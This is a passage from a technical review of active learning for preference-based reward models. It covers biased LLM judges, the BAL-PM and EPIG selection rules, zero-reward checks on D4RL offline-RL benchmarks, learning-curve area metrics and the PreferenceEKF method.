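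Selection can also make the labels less reliable. Researchers who use a language model as the judge may first check its labels against people's on a random sample. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that errors which cancel out on that sample need not cancel out on the selected pairs. For instance, a judge might overrate long answers to coding questions and short answers to everything else. These biases could offset each other over a balanced pool, but if the acquisition function mostly picks coding questions, the reward model learns that longer is better. If the same judge labels the test set, this mistake would raise the reward model's measured accuracy.

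### One method on two test sets

How well information gain, an acquisition function usually called BALD, performed turned out to depend on the test set. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why BALD had failed to beat random selection for language-model preferences in a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving.

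They blamed redundancy. Comparisons are labelled in batches (320 at a time in their experiments), but the information gain of each is computed as if it were the only one. If one comparison scores highly, similar ones do too, so the batch fills up with near-duplicates. In their first batch, BALD sometimes picked the same prompt more than ten times.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts. It represents each prompt as a vector taken from a language model, and picks the comparison with the highest value of

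$$\text{information gain} + \beta\,\big[\log D(x) - \psi(n(x)+1)\big].$$

Here $D(x)$ is the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all the prompts, and $n(x)$ is the number of comparisons selected so far whose prompts lie within that distance. The digamma function $\psi$ behaves much like a logarithm. The bonus is large for prompts in sparse regions and shrinks as the method selects their neighbours. BAL-PM updates $n(x)$ after every pick, so the batch stays varied even though the information gains don't change until the next round of training.

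The information gains come from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, which makes retraining cheap. The pool held about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with human labels from an earlier project. Melo and colleagues measured held-out log-likelihood on two test sets, over five runs:

| Test set | Comparisons | BALD against random selection | Labels saved by BAL-PM against random selection |
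| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts, same source as the pool | 50,719 | No gain | 33% |
| News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | 2,284 | Some gain | 68% |

If random selection needed 12,000 labels to reach a given score, BAL-PM would need about 8,000 for Reddit posts and 3,800 for news. Someone who used only the Reddit test set would conclude that BALD is useless here, while someone who used only the news test set would conclude that it works.

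It isn't clear why the savings were larger on news. Varied training prompts may transfer better to a new kind of text, but BALD also gained on news, and its batches were less varied than random ones. The news result is also based on far fewer comparisons.

The Reddit result is more robust. BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed by 31–33% with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters, and with 24,000 labels it matched a reward model trained on the whole dataset. Removing either the bonus or the information gain made it worse, as did replacing information gain with predictive entropy. The latter is expected with such noisy labels, since annotators in datasets like this one typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

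To decide when to stop training, every method used a separate validation set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than BAL-PM selected in the whole experiment. A project that had to pay for those labels would save a much smaller share of its total labelling cost, though this doesn't make the comparison with random selection unfair.

Neither test set shows how a policy would perform, because both contain summaries written before the experiment, and Melo and colleagues didn't train a language model against their reward models. They ran a toy check in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true reward is highest when the two add up to 1. As the training set grew, log-likelihood and the best-of-N win rate rose together. But the check varied only the number of labels, not how they were selected, and Melo and colleagues kept it simple to avoid problems with optimization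 and changing distributions. It therefore can't show whether BAL-PM's gains would lead to a better policy.

Later evaluations have come somewhat closer to testing the policy. Besides testing on a random split, Zhao and Jun had a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The reward model picked one response per prompt, and two larger reward models graded the picks. Their method improved on the alternatives in both tests, so what the reward model learned from old dialogue pairs was also useful for judging a newer model's responses.

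The paper reports that improvement as a percentage of the competing method's gain over picking a response at random, so a large percentage can reflect a small absolute difference. If random picks average 1.00, the competing method 1.02 and the paper's method 1.03, the improvement is 50%. The paper leaves open how the reward model's performance affects a trained policy.

### Naming the target inside the selection rule

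If the relevant test distribution is known in advance, the acquisition function can aim at it. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed a rule that does this, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). For a candidate comparison $c$ with unknown label $\ell$, BALD and EPIG are

$$\text{BALD}(c) = I(\ell;\theta \mid c), \qquad \text{EPIG}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{c_* \sim p_*}\big[I(\ell;\ell_* \mid c, c_*)\big],$$

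where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. BALD concerns the model's parameters $\theta$, whereas EPIG measures what $\ell$ would reveal about the label $\ell_*$ of another comparison $c_*$, drawn from a target distribution $p_*$ that the researcher chooses.

A small example has four reward models. Models 1 and 2 score long answers higher, and 3 and 4 score short ones higher. Models 1 and 3 also reward emoji, and 2 and 4 don't. In the target comparisons, the answers differ only in length. Models 1 and 2 give the longer answer a 0.9 probability of being preferred, and models 3 and 4 give it 0.1.

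| Candidate comparison | Probability that the first answer wins, by model | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long against short | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Emoji against no emoji | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.71 | 0 |

BALD gives both candidates the same score, but resolving the disagreement about emoji doesn't help predict any target label. If a fifth of the target comparisons differed in emoji instead of length, the EPIG scores would become 0.33 for the length candidate and 0.08 for the emoji candidate.

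The difference between the two rules can be arbitrarily large. Bickford Smith and colleagues construct a case where someone wants to predict a function on inputs between 0 and 1 but observes it at more and more points, further and further from that range. The information about the whole function grows without limit, while the information about its values in that range shrinks to zero.

The physicist David MacKay proposed a version of this idea in 1992, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) revived it under the name EPIG. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data. However, *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG doesn't account for whether a label would help set the model's hyperparameters.

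Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on classification, not preferences. In one experiment with a pool of 100,000 points in a plane, BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept choosing points at the far edges, a problem EPIG didn't have. The pool and the test set came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them can't have been the cause. A larger pool contains more unusual points for BALD to select.

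In another experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. Some of that advantage came from information about the task, since random selection uses about four-fifths of its labels on irrelevant digits. But EPIG still performed strongly when it drew its target examples from the pool, without information about which digits mattered.

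EPIG needs examples from the target distribution but no labels for them. In preference learning, the current policy could therefore generate the target responses, and no one would have to judge them, although they would need refreshing as the policy changed. Melo and colleagues listed both prediction-oriented selection and tests on trained policies as future work.

Du and colleagues bring a related idea to preferences. Their rule starts from a chosen distribution of prompts and gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy's choices among the responses to those prompts. It also discounts information that might reflect the judge's bias instead of people's preferences. They compared selection methods on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, averaging over 17 judges, 15 label budgets and 15 random splits:

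| Selection method | Held-out accuracy | Held-out log-likelihood | Policy regret (thousandths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 57.10% | −0.6784 | 13.42 |
| Random | 58.22% | −0.6727 | 4.88 |
| Policy weighting only | 58.21% | −0.6705 | 2.81 |
| D-optimality | 58.19% | −0.6703 | 2.45 |
| Policy weighting and bias adjustment | 58.27% | −0.6699 | 1.99 |

The last four methods are within 0.08 percentage points of each other in accuracy, but random selection, which ranks second in accuracy, has about two and a half times the regret of the full method. Ranking all five methods by log-likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by regret, but the differences in log-likelihood are also tiny.

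Policy weighting specifies a target, but without an adjustment for the judge's bias it led to higher regret than D-optimality, which has no target. The regret is also only a proxy for policy quality. Du and colleagues computed the policies by applying the formula from which DPO starts to fixed sets of responses, and compared them with the policy implied by a reward model fitted to separate human labels. They didn't train a language model, so the policies could not move towards responses outside those sets.

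## Control benchmarks on which the reward hardly matters

Policy quality is also a misleading measure when the training algorithm would produce a good policy from any reward. Active selection then ties with random selection, even if its labels were more useful. Many of the simulated-robot tasks that researchers use to test preference learning have this problem.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

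Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without trying out actions and observing the results as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The offline setting suits preference learning on robots because people can compare existing clips and no half-trained policy has to run on real hardware.

Offline algorithms must estimate the value of actions that the data don't contain, without being able to try them. If an estimate is too high, the policy will choose that action and the error will go uncorrected. These algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

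The best-known benchmark is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks that each pair a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for evaluating the final policy. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed goal, but the data show it travelling between random goals. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated runners, with datasets recorded from an untrained policy ("random"), a partly trained one ("medium") or a fully trained one ("expert"). "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training a policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. Other tasks involve a robot arm in a kitchen and traffic merging onto a highway.

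### Training on a reward of zero

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, checked whether these tasks need a reward at all. They replaced every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward, so the rewards no longer indicated which behaviour was better. They then trained policies with four common offline algorithms: advantage-weighted regression (AWR), batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR) and conservative Q-learning (CQL).

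Here are some of the true returns with AWR, averaged over three seeds. The fall is the percentage by which the best return in the other three columns is below the true-reward policy's return.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 66.7% |
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 45.9% |
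| Traffic merge, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 27.0% |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 539.1% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.7% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 25% and kept the first five tasks. The fall was at most 17% on the other twelve datasets.

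Two of the five tasks are doubtful. The kitchen task is exactly at the threshold, and its scores are tiny. On HalfCheetah random, the percentage is huge because it is calculated by dividing by 11.0, a return so low that the policy hardly learned to run even with the true reward. The 2023 journal version instead divides by the difference between the true-reward score and the worst of the other three, and lowers the threshold to 20%. HalfCheetah random then scores 20.0%, and the same five tasks remain.

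Whether a benchmark passes the zero-reward test also depends on the algorithm. AWR learned almost nothing from HalfCheetah random, but the dataset was a good test with CQL, which reached 3,141 with the true reward and −159 with zero reward. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, replacing the true reward with zero reduced performance by 5% with AWR and 80% with CQL.

### Why a policy can do well without a reward

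AWR is a weighted form of imitation. It makes each recorded action more likely, with a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the total reward recorded from that point on, $V$ is the estimated average for that state, and $\beta$ is a constant (again unrelated to the one in DPO). If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are zero too, so every action gets a weight of 1. AWR then becomes behavioural cloning, which simply copies the data. When the data come from an expert, copying is enough. BEAR shows this most clearly: on HalfCheetah expert it scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero.

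A policy can even learn from a constant reward, provided it isn't zero. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, one lasting 20 more steps and the other 10, with a reward of 1 per step. Then $R$ is 20 and 10, and $V$ is 15. With $\beta = 5$, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, so AWR weights the longer recording about seven times as heavily. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls over, so a positive constant rewards staying upright. On all five Hopper datasets, AWR did better with the average reward than with zero.

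Policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes beat both the policy that produced the data and a direct copy of it, so imitation can't fully explain their performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to find out why. The rewards they used included zero rewards, random rewards, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

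Their explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic about anything outside the data, so in effect they maximise the given reward subject to staying within the data for the long term. It also relies on the data often containing few long-lasting behaviours that aren't also good. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm heads for the key even with the reward reversed, because every other route eventually leads outside the data.

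The effect was weaker where the data included several ways to survive. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. Its medium-expert dataset contains recordings that range from useless to nearly perfect, and policies trained on it got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and another walking robot, policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true reward. More varied data are therefore a better test of a learned reward.

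Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check, and they propose a score for it:

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\ 0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is the estimated best return and the other terms are the returns from the three wrong rewards. The higher the score, the less the reward matters. This uses the worst of the wrong rewards, while Shin and colleagues' percentage uses the best of the uninformative ones. Suppose the best return is 100, zero reward gives 95 and the reversed reward gives 10. The score is then only 1.1, which suggests that the reward matters a lot, but Shin and colleagues would see a fall of 5% and drop the task. For testing label selection theirs is probably the better rule, since a reward model trained on too few labels is more likely to be vague than backwards.

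### Active against random selection on the five tasks

Shin and colleagues then compared random selection with ensemble disagreement and information gain. They ran both acquisition functions with an ensemble of seven reward models, and again with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network and treats the varying predictions as if they came from different models. A program labelled each pair without error by comparing true returns. They started with five randomly chosen pairs in the mazes and 50 in HalfCheetah, then added one and ten per round, respectively.

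The held-out accuracies after five and ten rounds, in per cent, were:

| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-shaped maze | 81.8, 86.7 | 81.7, 91.6 | 77.0, 86.2 | 87.4, 89.3 | 71.5, 75.5 |
| Medium maze | 64.6, 68.6 | 65.0, 78.3 | 63.8, 82.4 | 63.6, 79.5 | 69.2, 75.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.4, 87.3 | 85.2, 94.2 | 86.6, 94.4 | 87.5, 92.7 | 83.3, 91.3 |
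| Traffic merge | 80.8, 84.1 | 82.9, 88.1 | 82.5, 86.1 | 84.6, 88.4 | 83.9, 89.3 |
| Kitchen | 96.4, 97.8 | 98.1, 98.6 | 96.7, 98.4 | 97.3, 99.0 | 95.3, 98.6 |

The next table shows the returns of the AWR policies, averaged over three seeds and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the true-reward policy scores 100. The last column shows the better of the zero-reward and average-reward runs on the same scale.

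| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain | No information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-shaped maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 13 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 | −11 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 80 |
| Traffic merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 | −73 |
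| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 | 75 |

In the U-shaped maze, reward-model accuracy and policy return give mostly the same ranking. Ensemble disagreement has the highest accuracy after ten rounds and the highest return, and dropout information gain is last on both. But the returns are for policies trained on the reward models from round five, when ensemble disagreement and random selection were equally accurate, so their 15-point difference in return appeared before any difference in accuracy.

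In the medium maze, all four active methods beat random selection on accuracy by at least seven points, but only ensemble disagreement beat it on return, measured at round ten. Ensemble information gain was the most accurate method, yet its policy was no better than the one from random selection. Both dropout methods produced much worse policies than random selection did.

On HalfCheetah, every active method was more accurate than random selection after ten rounds, but only the two ensemble methods had higher returns after 15 rounds. Differences between policies look small on this scale because the random policy does so badly that a reward with no information scores 80.

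Accuracy and return conflict most sharply in traffic merge, where the ranking of the five methods by return is the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy after ten rounds. Random selection has the lowest accuracy and the highest return. In the kitchen benchmark, accuracies range only from 97.8% to 99.0%, while returns range from 48.5 to 158.8, and the most accurate method has the worst policy.

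Each task allows four comparisons with random selection, which makes 20 in all. The active method had higher accuracy after ten rounds in 18 of them but a higher return in only eight. The two measures pointed the same way in eight. For ensemble disagreement alone they agreed on four tasks out of five, with traffic merge the exception. (Both versions of the study state that ensemble disagreement beat random selection on all five tasks, which their own table of returns contradicts.)

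With three seeds, a single unusual run can decide a comparison. The journal version adds interquartile means, which give outlying runs less weight, for every task here except traffic merge. Using them shrinks ensemble disagreement's lead over random selection from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah, but increases it from 25 to 63 in the kitchen. The accuracy gains look fairly consistent, but the returns are not reliable enough to rank the methods.

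Changing the offline algorithm also changed which selection method scored best. With CQL instead of AWR, ensemble disagreement fell behind random selection in both mazes (54.8 against 87.0, and 33.1 against 41.1). In the medium maze, ensemble information gain had only matched random selection with AWR, but it scored 115.4 with CQL.

Shin and colleagues also collected 100 labels from each of six people in the medium maze and trained on 15 of each person's labels, chosen either at random or actively by ensemble disagreement. The raw returns averaged 119.8 with random selection and 117.3 with active selection. When they chose 15 from the pooled 600 labels, the returns were 122.5 and 122.6. Training with zero reward gives a return of 34.5 in that maze, and training with the true reward gives 134.6, so the labels did improve the policy. How they were chosen made little difference, perhaps because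 the pools were too small to offer much choice.

On the discarded tasks, a tie between selection methods is much weaker evidence that active selection doesn't help the policy. On HalfCheetah medium, all five methods scored between 94 and 103 on the normalized scale, and using the average reward, which requires no labels, scored 97. Someone who tested only on this task might conclude that active selection improves reward-model accuracy without helping the policy, but the task could hardly have shown a benefit.

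### Control runs

A policy test is informative only if a good reward would produce a good policy and a bad reward would produce a bad one. In the medium maze, BEAR scored 18.6 with the true reward, below the random policy's 44.8. The formula gives a fall of 0% both here, where the policy failed with the true reward, and for AWR on Hopper medium, where the policy succeeded without it.

Checking both conditions takes a few extra training runs and no labels. These runs keep the main experiment's algorithm, dataset and training time and change only the reward. Training on the true reward shows how well the policy could do. Training on zero, constant, random and reversed rewards shows how well it does without useful labels, and a policy that directly copies the data shows how much imitation explains. If the uninformative runs come close to the true-reward run, the task can't separate one selection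 method from another.

Some researchers now avoid D4RL because of the survival instinct. For example, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly uses a different set of control tasks. But the D4RL datasets are still easy to get. The public library that *Minari* (2026) describes has 31 of them, and Zhou and Biyik use D4RL in their 2026 experiments.

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets and ran the controls on them first. Eight of their tasks have a robot arm do things such as press buttons and open drawers, with data recorded while a policy was still learning. Averaged over these tasks, policies succeeded 86% of the time with the true reward and 10% with zero reward, which leaves plenty of room for a better reward model to improve the policy.

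Active selection still made almost no difference. With 500 labels and six seeds, the average success rate was 43% for ensemble disagreement and 40% for random pairs. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 43% and 44%.

A zero reward is a crude control, because the reward models from two selection methods usually differ far less from each other than a zero reward differs from the true one. Choi and colleagues have finer evidence that success on their tasks depends on the labels. Flipping up to 30% of the labels lowered success rates. How the labels were collected also mattered. Their method places each new clip in a ranked list and trains on every pair that the list implies. When both used 500 labels and the same modified preference formula, this method averaged 75% success, against 54% for random pairs. Since better use of the same label budget raised success rates, the benchmark is unlikely to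 explain the tie between active and random selection. That tie was found for ensemble disagreement at 500 labels or more, though, and active selection may matter more at the much smaller budgets that Shin and colleagues used in the mazes.

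## An active-learning gain that left the policies equal

Active selection can help at one label budget and not at another, so researchers often test the reward model repeatedly as they collect labels and plot its scores as a learning curve. Curves that cross are hard to compare by eye, and so are dozens of curves at once, so researchers commonly reduce each curve to its average height. Zhou and Biyik did this for five kinds of reward model. By that measure, active selection clearly helped three of them, but policies trained on the different reward models all performed about equally well.

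### The area under a learning curve

Suppose a reward model scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ after $n_1 < \dots < n_K$ labels. Joining the points with straight lines divides the area under the curve into trapezoids. The normalized area is their sum divided by the width of the label range:

$$A = \frac{1}{n_K - n_1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(n_{k+1}-n_k)\,\frac{s_k+s_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Dividing the area by the width keeps it on the same scale as the scores, so accuracies give a number between 0 and 1. Some benchmarks, such as *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023), average the scores instead, which gives the first and last points full weight rather than half.

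Here are invented accuracies for two reward models:

| Labels | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.735 | 0.74 |

Up to 400 labels, the area for active selection is

$$\frac{0.60/2 + 0.66 + 0.70 + 0.72/2}{3} = 0.673,$$

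and the area for random selection is 0.685. Random selection wins, although active selection ends with the better reward model. Up to 800 labels, active selection wins by 0.725 to 0.709. The lead changes hands at about 550 labels, so two studies with identical data could reach opposite conclusions because one stopped at 500 labels and the other at 600.

The area is the expected score if the money is equally likely to run out at any point in the range. It therefore suits a project with an unknown budget better than one that will train a policy only after spending the whole budget. At 300 labels, both reward models in the example have an accuracy of 0.70, but the areas are 0.655 and 0.675. The difference comes entirely from earlier reward models, which the second kind of project would never use.

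### Endpoints and label savings

One alternative is to compare the scores at the final budget. Another is to fix a target score and count the labels each method needs to reach it. With straight lines between the points, the example gives:

| Target accuracy | Labels with active selection | Labels with random selection | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.68 | 250 | 200 | 1.25 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
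| 0.72 | 400 | 500 | 0.80 |
| 0.74 | 467 | 800 | 0.58 |
| 0.79 | 800 | Not reached | – |

The number of labels is closest to what a project pays for, but the comparison depends on the target. Active selection needs 25% more labels than random selection to reach 0.68 and 42% fewer to reach 0.74. Random selection never exceeds 0.74, so label counts can't be compared for higher targets.

*The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) reviewed how papers at six large AI conferences evaluated active learning from 2017 to 2024. Of the 306 papers that tested a selection method, 271 plotted learning curves, 169 compared scores at the final budget, and only 26 compared how many labels the methods needed to reach a target.

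Their own proposal is to express the saving as a single ratio. They fit both learning curves with one function that can stretch horizontally, for example

$$\hat p(x) = a_\infty\left(1 - e^{a_0 - x/b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the number of labels added since the start. The constants $a_\infty$ and $a_0$ are the same for both methods, and only $b$ differs. The speed-up factor is $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{random}}$, and a value of 0.6 means that active selection needs 60% as many labels as random selection to reach any given score.

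This works only if the ratio is about the same at every score. That was mostly true on four classification datasets, and when Kath and colleagues moved the stopping point, the speed-up factor changed less than the area did. In the invented example the ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.58, so no single factor describes it. Kath and colleagues also advise against using the factor when the curve goes up and down a lot, or when the labels have achieved less than roughly 20–30% of the possible improvement. A small label budget could easily fall short of that 20–30%.

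Reporting two measures avoids some of these problems. *Smooth Sailing* (2022) reports the area and the number of extra labels random selection needs to catch up. In the example, random selection needs 100 extra labels to match active selection at 400. Some studies cited in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) instead split the curve into parts. Splitting the example at 400 labels gives 0.673 for active selection and 0.685 for random selection in the first part, and 0.764 and 0.728 in the second, which is much more informative than the overall result.

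### Origins and criticism

*Learning active learning at the crossroads?* (2020) calls the area the de facto standard for evaluating active learning, though not a perfect one. An early prominent use was a 2010 competition, which Guyon, Cawley and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the Active Learning Challenge*, describe. Entrants' algorithms bought labels for several classification tasks, and the organisers ranked them by an area with a logarithmic label axis:

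$$\frac{2}{\log_2 T}\sum_i \frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2}\,\log_2\frac{t_{i+1}}{t_i} \;-\; 1.$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of labels collected so far, $T$ is the size of the pool, and $s_i$ is a score on which guessing gets 0.5. After the last labels are collected, the curve stays flat up to $T$.

On a logarithmic axis, going from 100 to 200 labels counts as much as going from 400 to 800. That is reasonable if the first labels matter most, but it can change the result. In the invented example, active selection led random selection by 0.016 on a linear axis, but the two tie at 0.694 up to 800 labels on a logarithmic one.

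In *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes*, Nikulin (2011), one of the entrants, objected that this score discouraged active learning. Every entrant started each task with a single label. Requesting 50 more covers $\log_2 51 \approx 5.7$ units of the axis, while going from 501 to 551 covers only 0.14, so the first request counted about 40 times as much as the later one. Requesting one huge batch was also better than requesting many small ones, because the straight line from the first score to the last passes above the low scores that small batches would have revealed. Nikulin calculated that jumping straight to the final number of labels would have raised the entry's score on five of the six tasks, in one case from 0.28 to 0.39, provided the final classifier was just as good.

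Cawley (2011), in *Baseline Methods for Active Learning*, found that purely random selection was competitive with more complex methods in the same competition. The scoring may have contributed to this, since random selection works just as well when all the labels are requested at once.

An early lead can distort the area under a learning curve even with an ordinary label axis. Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos (2014) point out in *When does Active Learning Work?* that each score on the curve depends heavily on the one before. If active selection gains a lead in the first few batches and then only keeps pace, that lead adds to its area at every later budget. They therefore compare the improvement from each batch. In the invented example, active selection improves more than random selection in all seven batches after the first, and its smaller area up to 400 labels comes from a bad first batch.

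The choice of summary often makes little difference. *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) ranked selection methods by the area under the curve and by three other summaries, and the rankings largely agreed. The choice is most likely to matter when the curves cross or lie close together, and they often lie close together in comparisons with random selection.

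The area under the learning curve is also noisy. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* found that with fewer than ten repetitions, lucky and unlucky draws of the same experiment gave very different areas. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends repeating the random baseline too, and reporting the active learner's area as a ratio to the baseline's over a stated range of budgets.

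### How Zhou and Biyik select comparisons

Estimating information gain requires many plausible reward models. Training each one separately is slow, so Zhou and Biyik developed PreferenceEKF, which produces them with less computation.

Their standard reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which still means more than 4,000 weights. A full description of the uncertainty would need a number for every pair of weights, or over 16 million. PreferenceEKF lets the weights $\theta$ vary in only 200 directions:

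$$\theta = \theta_* + Az.$$

To find these directions, the method trains the network for 420 steps on eight warm-up labels and records how the weights move. The columns of $A$ are the main directions of movement, $\theta_*$ is the vector of final weights, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The method then represents its uncertainty about the reward model as a Gaussian distribution over $z$.

Each new label updates that distribution through an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements. The filter treats the preference formula as a straight line near the current estimate. If $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of the label and $y$ is the label itself, the centre of the distribution moves by

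$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-\hat y),$$

where the gain $K$ tends to be larger when the current estimate is uncertain and the prediction is close to 50%.

Drawing 100 values of $z$ gives 100 reward models for computing information gain. The filter uses each label once, while the alternatives go back over all the labels after every new one. An active run took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 13 hours with the slowest alternative.

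Shin and colleagues used two of the four alternatives, a deep ensemble (here of five networks) and dropout. The other two are a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, and last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many plausible versions of the network's final layer while leaving the rest fixed.

### Active selection's gain in log-likelihood

The experiments used 12 D4RL datasets covering simulated runners, mazes, and a robot hand twirling a pen. Each method started with eight warm-up labels and then received 60 more, chosen either by information gain or at random. For each label, a simulated annotator compared two clips of 50 time steps. It chose between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true return, and picked the worse clip about 5–15% of the time.

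Zhou and Biyik measured held-out log-likelihood after every label, repeated each run with 12 random seeds, and compared the normalized areas:

| Reward model | Active minus random | p-value | Effect size | Active PreferenceEKF's lead over the active version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.59 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 4.93 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.36 | 0.25 |
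| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 1.92 | 0.01 |

The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation between runs, so it measures how consistent a difference is, not how useful. Last-layer MCMC gained less from active selection than the Laplace approximation did, but its effect size is twice as large because its runs varied less.

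The deep ensemble's gain is the only sizeable one. Zhou and Biyik don't define their normalization, but if they divided by the number of labels, a gain of 0.12 means that the ensemble gave the test labels about 13% more probability on average. For their own method, they conclude that active selection did about as well as random selection and no better. (Elsewhere they write that active selection helped all five methods, which the result for dropout contradicts.)

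The table also implies that PreferenceEKF with random selection scored about 0.04 higher than the deep ensemble with active selection. Under random selection, switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF raised the area by about 0.16, more than active selection did for the ensemble.

Some of that difference between methods is the kind of early lead that Evans and colleagues warned about. PreferenceEKF often scored much higher than the others after the warm-up labels, before any selection, and the area includes that lead at every later budget. Comparing active with random selection is fairer because both versions of a method start from the same warm-up stage.

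The gain depended partly on the acquisition function. Last-layer MCMC did clearly better with active selection than with random selection when it used information gain, but neither it nor PreferenceEKF did better with ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy. PreferenceEKF did especially badly with disagreement on the pen task with human data and on a large maze. Zhou and Biyik rank information gain first, disagreement second and entropy third. One would expect this ranking when labels are noisy, since disagreement and entropy can score nearly tied pairs highly.

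Simulated labels may also have contributed to the gain. In a separate test with preferences from crowd workers, active selection didn't beat random selection for any of the five methods, and all the log-likelihoods were poor. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a reward model built for one annotator can't represent.

### The policy test

Zhou and Biyik scored every time step in the dataset with the average of the sampled reward models. They then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates the value of recorded actions and imitates the better ones more strongly. They did this for the reward models from both active and random selection, with five seeds each.

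Averaged over the 12 tasks, the policies from all the reward models ended up with similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. On most individual tasks, active PreferenceEKF did about as well as the other methods. Neither the deep ensemble's gain of 0.12 nor dropout's much lower log-likelihood visibly affected the policies' returns.

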